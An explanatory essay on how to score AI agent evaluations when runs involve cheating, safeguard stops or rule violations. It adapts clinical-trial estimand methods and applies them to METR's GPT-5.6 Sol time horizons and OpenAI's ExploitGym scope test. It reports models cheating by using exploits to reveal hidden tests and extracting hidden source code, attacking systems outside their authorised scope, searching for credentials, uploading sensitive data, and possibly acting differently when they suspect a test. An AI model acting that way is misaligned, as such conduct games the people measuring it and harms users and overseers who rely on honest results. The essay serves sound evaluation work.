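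Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked the formula's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but is close to linear elsewhere. The formula therefore seems adequate for the longer tasks in the suite, but the suite has too few very long tasks to check whether it holds at 100 or 270 hours.

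### Three horizons for one model

On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by putting exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result.

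| Treatment of cheating runs | Strategy | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | Composite | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Remove | Discarding, which is not one of ICH's five strategies | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Treatment policy | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Other choices in METR's method have had much smaller effects. When METR moved to its January suite, the estimates it compared changed by −57% to +55%. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

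The scoring rule also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally because there are few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for them are guesses. Still, a 270-hour result would put GPT-5.6 Sol far above Opus 4.6 instead of roughly level with it.

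### Why 71 hours is not a measure of honest ability

The middle figure, 71 hours, is the horizon GPT-5.6 Sol would have had without cheating if the cheating runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the honest runs on tasks of the same length. This assumption is slightly weaker than the one needed to discard runs from a plain success rate, because the curve already accounts for length. But tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, as GPT-5's results show. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated mostly on tasks where it was stuck, 71 hours is probably too high.

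Discarding dishonest attempts left several long tasks without data, so the curve also depended more on shorter tasks and on the long ones the model had attempted honestly. The upper limit of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and nearly 900 times the lower limit. For the 11.3-hour estimate, the upper limit is eight times the lower limit.

The narrower interval does not make 11.3 hours a better estimate of what the model can do without cheating. METR calculates its intervals by resampling task families, tasks and runs. If every cheating run counts as a failure, resampling treats those failures as known results, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty about how the runs would have ended had the model not cheated.

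The lowest and highest figures are more useful as rough bounds. The honest horizon would be about 11.3 hours if none of the cheating runs could have succeeded legitimately, and more than 270 hours if all of them could have. The bounds are rough partly because the lower figure still counts any cheating that METR missed as success. Extra successes on short tasks can also make the curve steeper and so reduce the estimated horizon.

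### Why METR endorsed none of the figures

METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. The 11.3-hour estimate depends on how well METR detected cheating and on its decision to score cheating as failure. The 71-hour estimate is too uncertain to use, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. METR also thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different result even under the standard rule.

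METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than a working measurement would have been. A model that cheats on METR's tasks may cheat on other benchmarks too, so OpenAI's scores are informative only if somebody also checked those runs for cheating. The trend shows what to expect from a typical new model, so it can't be used to detect one that departs from it.

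METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What a safety case, a buyer and a forecaster need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If that argument depends on the model being unable to do something dangerous, 11.3 hours is the wrong figure to use, because it could be far below the model's real ability. Some of the cheating required skills that matter for safety. A model that can build an exploit into a submission to extract hidden tests has shown some hacking ability, but that run scores zero under the standard rule.

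The 270-hour figure is more cautious, but it is hard to base an argument on because it is an extrapolation. The developer would do better to close the loopholes, rerun the tasks, and test hacking ability separately. Closing loopholes is ongoing work. METR had already changed or removed some tasks in January because they were easy to cheat on, and GPT-5.6 Sol still found other loopholes.

For a buyer, 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three figures, because a company that orders a working program doesn't want one that only appears to pass its tests. But few companies would accept a 50% success rate. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter. With a slope of 0.5, a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 1.7 hours.

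A buyer also needs to know how often the model oversteps in ordinary work, where there is usually no hidden test suite to extract. Transformer reports, from OpenAI's documentation, that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees. One such action was uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. The rate was much higher than for GPT-5.5. If it held elsewhere and incidents were independent, a team that gave the model 300 tasks would have a 53% chance of at least one incident. OpenAI advises users to supervise the model, especially during long coding sessions.

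Forecasters mostly need every model scored by the same rule, which METR's standard rule provides. On the January suite, the time horizon of leading models since 2023 doubled about every 131 days. The step from 11.3 to 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at that rate. A forecaster who plots this model therefore has to accept at least that much uncertainty.

The trend is steadier than its individual points. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but those variations changed the human times and not how cheating was scored. Using one scoring rule throughout keeps the trend reliable only if the rate of cheating stays about the same. If newer models cheat more, the standard rule will fail them on more tasks they could have completed honestly, and the trend will understate how quickly their abilities are growing.

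### GPT-5.4 and earlier models

The gap seems to have been much smaller for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. A news article by Smith, labelled as AI-generated, gives a horizon of 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure and 13 hours when it counts as success. That is a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at the 131-day doubling rate.

These figures are less certain than those for GPT-5.6 Sol. The article attributes them to an observer who shared METR's preliminary results, and METR's update log records only that it added GPT-5.4 on April 10, 2026. The article also describes the time horizon as how long a model can work autonomously, a misreading that METR warns against. If the figures are right, though, the gap between the two treatments grew from about twofold to more than twentyfold within three months.

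METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. The summary of its report led with a single time horizon estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. The whole range was well within the task lengths METR's suite could measure, so a moderate error in the horizon mattered less than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A longer task suite in November 2026

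METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

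Longer tasks should make high estimates less dependent on extrapolation, but they don't prevent cheating and may give an agent more time to look for a loophole. Human scoring removes one way to cheat, because there is no hidden test file to extract, but an agent could still mislead a reviewer with invented results.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra is probably stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, since it broke into UK AISI's test network in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the 40-hour figure is about right, the 270-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was probably much too high. This is weak evidence, because the task suites differ and the 40-hour figure may depend on how METR scored any cheating.

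It is unclear whether the gap between scores that count cheating as failure and scores that count it as success has narrowed on METR's tasks. Finding out would require both scores for the same recent model. Another test suggests that some newer models cheat less. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates across 25 scenarios, published by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026. The rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

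Even a low overall cheating rate can change a time horizon substantially if the cheating happens mostly on the longest tasks. In the January suite, the five tasks of 16 hours or more account for 30 of 1,368 runs. A model that cheated in all 30 and nowhere else would have a cheating rate of 2.2%, but discarding those runs would leave no evidence about tasks of that length.

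## Choosing a scoring rule in advance and reporting it

METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs, and each suited a different reader. Most evaluators have room for only one headline figure, so they have to decide whom it is for. In Deng and colleagues' summary of its addendum, ICH likewise expects trial investigators to choose, before they analyse the data, a strategy that fits the clinical question. Different strategies are likely to serve different stakeholders, according to *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025).

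### Matching the rule to the decision

The table suggests a starting point for four common questions about agents.

| Question | Stops and blocks | Violations | How to run the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the most a model could do if misused? | Hypothetical: no safeguard intervenes | Treatment policy: a forbidden route to the dangerous result still counts | Safeguards off, in isolation |
| Does a product work under its rules? | Treatment policy: an unfinished task fails | Composite: failure | Safeguards as customers get them |
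| Which of two agents is more able? | Hypothetical: no safeguard intervenes | Hypothetical: loopholes closed | Same repaired tasks and budget for both |
| What does a safeguard cost? | Treatment policy, once with the safeguard on and once with it off | Composite in both conditions | Subtract one score from the other |

For the misuse question, switching off the filters does not remove refusals that the model learned in training. OpenAI counts these refusals as successes in some tests, which gives an upper bound on ability. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's description of the method, suggests that a few of GPT-6 Astra's large gains may be artefacts of this scoring.

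An upper bound that counts every refusal as a correct answer can rise just because a model refuses more often. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 questions and gets 50 of the other 90 right, so its upper bound is 60%. The next version is equally able but refuses 40 questions and gets about 33 of the other 60 right, so its upper bound rises to about 73%. The bound is still valid, but readers need the number of refusals to tell whether the model has improved.

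For the product question, a false alarm that ends a run should count against the product, because the customer loses that work too.

To measure how much a safeguard lowers an agent's performance, the evaluator needs to count violations as failures both with and without the safeguard. If an agent completes 56% of tasks without violations when a filter is off and 50% when it is on, the filter lowers performance by six percentage points. An evaluator who counted every success would also treat the rule-breaking successes that the filter prevented as lost performance. That would have happened in *OSGuard*, where the plain success rate fell although the agent completed just as many tasks safely.

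### Different rules for different events

Most estimands in later-stage drug trials involve at least two kinds of intercurrent event, according to *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). Investigators don't have to treat them all alike. *Interpret the estimand framework from a causal inference perspective* (Zeng, 2024) describes an approach for patients who take additional medicines, in which the analyst uses the outcome as it occurred if the protocol allows the medicine, and estimates what the outcome would have been without it if the protocol prohibits it.

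Drury and colleagues also describe the "attributable estimand", which splits events by cause. If a patient stops treatment because of side effects or because the drug isn't working, the analyst records a poor outcome. If the reason is unrelated to the drug, the analyst estimates what would have happened had the patient not stopped. An evaluator could fail the runs that a safeguard stopped for a real violation, and estimate the outcome only for false alarms.

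Having reviewers judge which stops were false alarms can make a result depend much less on guesswork. Suppose they judge that 4 of agent A's 10 stops and 5 of agent B's 20 were false alarms. If violations count as failures, A scores between 50 and 54 and B between 40 and 45. A leads even if all of B's wrongly stopped runs would have succeeded and none of A's would have.

The events may also affect one another. In a type 2 diabetes trial discussed by Olarte Parra and colleagues, some patients needed insulin as a rescue treatment and some stopped taking their assigned drug. For such trials, the European Medicines Agency recommends a hypothetical strategy for rescue treatment and a treatment policy strategy for stopping the drug. But without insulin, more patients would probably have stopped their drug because it wasn't controlling their blood sugar. The analyst therefore has to choose whether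 to use the stopping that occurred in the trial or the stopping that would have occurred without rescue treatment.

Olarte Parra and colleagues prefer the first. The second combines outcomes from a world without rescue with behaviour from a world with it. No trial could produce that combination, even in principle, and they doubt the result would be useful.

For agents, the equivalent mistake would be to estimate how runs would have ended with the filter off but count only the violations the agent committed with it on. When a run continues past the point where the filter would have stopped it, the agent can commit more violations, and the score should include them.

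The order of events matters for estimation too. Olarte Parra and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials of 2,000 patients under each of three assumptions about which event affected which. Analysing only the patients without rescue gave a biased estimate under all three. When the events influenced each other, only the weighting method that matched their true order was unbiased. In medicine the order can be unclear, but a harness can timestamp every block and tool call.

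### Two mixtures for agents A and B

Let *q* again be the probability that an affected run would have ended in a clean success, and assume it is the same for both agents.

Suppose a company forbids violations but has a looser filter than the test laboratory. It would count violations as failures and treat stops as hypothetical. A then scores 50 + 10*q* and B scores 40 + 20*q*, so A never scores lower than B.

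Another company will use the laboratory's filter, but its own work doesn't contain the loopholes in the test. It would count stops as failures and estimate how the rule-breaking runs would have gone with the loopholes closed. A again scores 50 + 10*q*, but B scores 40 + 30*q*, so B overtakes A when *q* exceeds 1/2. For example, A leads 53 to 49 at *q* = 0.3, and B leads 61 to 57 at *q* = 0.7. This assumes that closing the loopholes would not change how often the filter stops either agent.

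The next table puts these mixtures beside the example's other scores. Ranges run from *q* = 0 to *q* = 1.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy: every verdict stands | 58 | 65 | B |
| Composite: violations and stops fail | 50 | 40 | A |
| Hypothetical: no stops, no violations | 50 to 70 | 40 to 90 | A if *q* is below 1/3 |
| Mixture: violations fail, stops hypothetical | 50 to 60 | 40 to 60 | A, with a tie at *q* = 1 |
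| Mixture: loopholes closed, stops fail | 50 to 60 | 40 to 70 | A if *q* is below 1/2 |
| Mixture: violations count, stops hypothetical | 58 to 68 | 65 to 85 | B |
| Partial credit for stopped runs only | 54 | 54 | Tie |
| Partial credit for all runs without a violation | 69 | 59 | A |
| Discarding affected runs | 62.5 | 80 | B |

The partial-credit rows use the invented progress figures from earlier. There is no principal-stratum score because the totals don't show which tasks would trigger an event with each agent.

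### Testing how fragile a conclusion is

A tipping point, such as *q* = 1/2, is usually easy to calculate. It is harder to judge whether the unknown outcomes could plausibly be that favourable to the trailing agent.

Suppose the loopholes are closed in the mixture, but *q* can differ between the two agents. B starts ten successes behind, so to lead it needs at least 11 more successes from its 30 rule-breaking runs than A gets from its 10. If A would have succeeded honestly in 4 of its runs, B would have to succeed honestly in at least 15 of its own.

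To judge whether 15 is plausible, the evaluator can look at the tasks on which B broke a rule. Suppose B succeeded in 20% of its clean runs on those tasks. That rate is probably too high for the rule-breaking runs, because an agent is more likely to cheat when it is stuck. Even at that rate, B would have only about 6 successes out of 30, so A's lead looks safe from this objection. If B had succeeded in 70% of those clean runs, 15 would be quite plausible and the evaluator shouldn't name a winner.

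The assumption of equal *q* needs the same scrutiny in the mixture where A is "never behind". B would take the lead if 11 of its 20 stopped runs would have succeeded and none of A's would have.

Counting runs like this requires no statistical model. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) compares model-based and model-free methods for trials that measure the time until an event. It presents the model-free methods as neglected, and covers how to choose a method and assess clinical plausibility.

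A tipping point doesn't account for chance. With 100 independent runs per agent, the ten-point gap between 50% and 40% has a standard error of about seven points, so A's lead is uncertain even at *q* = 0. With 1,000 runs each and the same proportions, A's lead in the closed-loophole mixture would exceed the usual 95% margin of error only if *q* were below about 0.3. An evaluator should report this stricter threshold along with the tipping point of 1/2.

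ICH uses "sensitivity analysis" for checks on how robust the main analysis is, such as varying *q*. Switching from the composite score to treatment policy changes the question, so it isn't a sensitivity analysis, and B's lead of 65 to 58 doesn't make A's lead in clean successes less secure.

### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

B's developer could truthfully publish a success rate of 40%, 65% or 80%. If it chooses after seeing the results, it has a reason to pick 80% and describe the other runs as invalid. A's developer would prefer the composite score and could defend it as the responsible choice. Each company could then claim to have the better agent without publishing a false number.

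Choosing a scoring rule after seeing the results also makes chance differences look like real ones. Suppose a developer's agent and a competitor are equally good, and each of three defensible scoring rules favours the developer's agent half the time. If the rules gave independent results, at least one would favour it 87.5% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the rules score the same runs and their results are correlated, but it would exceed 50% whenever the rules can disagree.

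Other scoring choices raise the same problem. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports each score as the maximum at any effort setting. If a model had a true success rate of 50% at each of five settings and made 100 runs at each, its best score would average about 56%. The announcement also discloses that, on a health benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Claude Fable 5.1 refused. That rule probably gave OpenAI's competitor a higher score than counting refusals as failures would have. Readers can allow for both choices because OpenAI disclosed them, but disclosure doesn't show whether a developer made a choice before or after it saw the scores.

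A dated plan does. It should specify the definitions of events, the scoring rule for each, the number of runs, the policy on repeats and the threshold at which the detector flags a run. The threshold should be set in advance because a developer that tests its own model benefits when the detector misses violations. In the earlier calculation, B overtook A when the detector caught only 40% of violations. If the developer doesn't want to publish the plan before launch, an outside evaluator can hold it.

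Planning in advance also makes a report easier to check. ECRIN, a European network that supports clinical research, explains in its summary of the addendum that clear estimands and replicable plans let regulators concentrate on assumptions instead of having to reconstruct what the trial was meant to estimate.

No plan will cover every event, because agents find loopholes that nobody expected. ICH requires investigators to amend the protocol if they change the estimand. An evaluator can do the same by dating the change, explaining it and also publishing the score under the original rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, includes a log of dated changes. For example, OpenAI corrected its health benchmark scores on September 22 after finding a misconfiguration.

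### A reporting template

*ICH E9 Addendum adopted* summarises the addendum's guidance on trial protocols and reports. Investigators should define a primary estimand, choose the main method of estimation in advance and plan a sensitivity analysis. They should also report how many intercurrent events of each kind occurred in each group, and when. The template below adapts this guidance to agents and adds detection accuracy, since evaluators have to find violations before they can count them.

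| Item | What to state | Entry for agents A and B |
|---|---|---|
| System and safeguard | Model version, harness, effort setting, budget; safeguard version, strictness, and what happens after a refusal | Same harness, tasks and budget; filter on at its customer settings; no fallback model |
| Event definitions | What counts as a violation, stop, takeover, refusal or crash; whether failed attempts to cheat count | A violation is any forbidden action that took effect |
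| Counts | Runs in every category, with the timing of and reason for each event | A: 50 clean successes, 30 clean failures, 8 successes and 2 failures with a violation, 10 stops. B: 40, 10, 25, 5, 20 |
| Main estimand | One score, with its rule for each event and its margin of error | Clean completion with the filter on: A 50%, B 40%; difference 10 points, 95% interval about −4 to 24 |
| Alternatives | Scores for other readers, and any tipping point | All successes: A 58%, B 65%. Loopholes closed: B leads if *q* is above 1/2 |
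| Detection accuracy | Detection and false-alarm rates for each agent, and how the evaluator measured them | People read 20 unflagged successes from each agent and found no violation |
| Changes | Anything that differs from the dated plan | None |

The row of counts is the most valuable because readers can use it to calculate most of the other scores. In the detection row, finding no violations in the sample does not rule out a few missed ones. If 4 of B's 40 unflagged successes contained a violation, a random sample of 20 would miss all four about 5% of the time.

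An announcement can summarize the main rows in two sentences: "With the filter on, A completed 50 of 100 runs without breaking a rule and B completed 40. B completed more runs in total (65, against 58 for A), but it broke a rule in 25 of them."

### Testing conduct apart from ability

Ordinary benchmarks measure conduct poorly because opportunities to break a rule arise by accident and differ from task to task. Evaluators can instead build a test that tempts the agent in the same way in every run.

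OpenAI did this with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks and capture a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. It developed the test after a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which difficult ExploitGym problems played a central part. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the infrastructure around the task, outside the authorised target. Reaching the second flag took substantial work, comparable to solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. An agent that respects its scope should leave that flag alone, however often its legitimate attempts fail.

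According to the launch announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The system card gives 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI listed the result under alignment and reported ability scores in a separate table. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%.

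Reporting the two separately preserves information that a composite score would lose. GPT-6 Astra legitimately solved only 1.3% of the problems in the scope test. If GPT-5.6 Sol also solved very few, both models would score close to zero on completion under policy, even though one attacked forbidden systems about half the time and the other never did.

The 0% applies only to this test. OpenAI warns that the test covers two planted services during unusually difficult challenges, so it provides limited evidence about other tasks. Its system card also includes a test in which UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly,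 it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

GPT-6 Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour. If the model attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the 12% result overstates the danger. A 0% result could understate the danger, because a model may also behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

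OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models and had a monitor flag actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 34 such actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but much smaller than the drop from 48% to 0%. When less serious flags were included, GPT-6 Astra was flagged more often than its predecessor for searching for credentials, so even a conduct score needs a breakdown by type of violation.

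### The target-trial objection

Some epidemiologists think the ICH strategies are the wrong place to start. In their October 2026 paper, Hernán and colleagues argue that researchers should first describe the target trial, which is the randomised trial that would answer their question. The description specifies who is eligible, which treatment strategies to compare, how patients are assigned to them, what outcome to measure, when follow-up starts and ends, and which contrast between the groups matters. They argue that researchers can't tell which later events are a problem until they have done this.

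They give the example of a man and a woman who stop taking semaglutide, a diabetes drug. The man stops because he dislikes his doctor, and the woman stops because of serious side effects. If the protocol tells patients to stop when side effects are serious, the woman has followed the treatment strategy and the man has not. An analyst using ICH's framework would start by listing both decisions to stop as intercurrent events.

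Hernán and colleagues accept that some ICH strategies correspond to sensible target trials. Treatment policy gives the effect of assigning a treatment, and the composite strategy redefines the outcome. They consider the hypothetical strategy useful for estimating the effect if everybody had followed a realistic protocol. They reject it for estimating the effect of withholding rescue medicine from patients who need it, because that effect is irrelevant to decisions and can't be estimated under reasonable assumptions. They find no feasible target trial for the principal-stratum and while-on-treatment strategies. They worry that investigators will declare a "hypothetical strategy" without realising that it generally requires adjustment for whatever influenced the event during the trial.

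Drury and colleagues answered earlier versions of this criticism in their 2025 defence of the framework. They concede that ICH caused confusion by not explaining how its terms relate to existing ideas about causation. But they reject the idea that only the effects of assignment and of adherence matter. A patient deciding whether to take a medicine may want to know what the medicine itself does, which a treatment-policy result obscures if many patients in the trial switched to something else. They also think a written list of events is easier for non-mathematicians to discuss than a formula.

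Drury and colleagues offer a counterexample on the while-on-treatment strategy, from a trial that compared the heart risks of arthritis drugs. In that trial, 68.8% of 24,081 patients stopped taking their assigned drug. They define a formal estimand for the risk while patients were taking each drug, and consider it clear when patients in both groups stop at similar times, as happened in the trial. When the times differ, they suggest dividing the number of events by the time on treatment.

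Zeng similarly expresses all five strategies with one formula. The treatment-policy strategy changes the definition of the treatment, the composite and while-on-treatment strategies change the outcome, and the principal-stratum strategy changes the population. The hypothetical strategy leaves the formula unchanged and treats the affected outcomes as missing. This answers the complaint that some strategies have no definite meaning, but a precisely defined quantity may still not be useful.

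Much of the dispute concerns experiments that doctors can't do but evaluators often can. Withholding a rescue drug may be unethical, but OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym without production safeguards and measured the result directly. The objection to hypothetical strategies is therefore weak when the evaluator can turn off a filter or close a loophole and repeat every run. It still applies to a score based on B choosing never to cheat, because no setting produces that agent. The warning about adjustment also applies fully to anyone who estimates a safeguards-off score from ordinary logs.

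The objections to the while-on-treatment and principal-stratum strategies need less change to apply to AI agents, although requests resolved per hour would be a reasonable measure for customer-service agents that are stopped at different times.

Starting from the target trial is good practice for benchmarks, whichever side is right about medicine. Before choosing a strategy, an evaluator can describe the test that would directly produce the desired number, including the safeguard settings, the rules, the tasks and the verdict for each possible ending. If the deployed product has a filter that ends suspicious sessions, the test includes that filter and treats a stop as an ordinary result. If no possible test could produce the number, as when it combines outcomes from a run without the filter and violations from a run with it, the evaluator should choose a different question.
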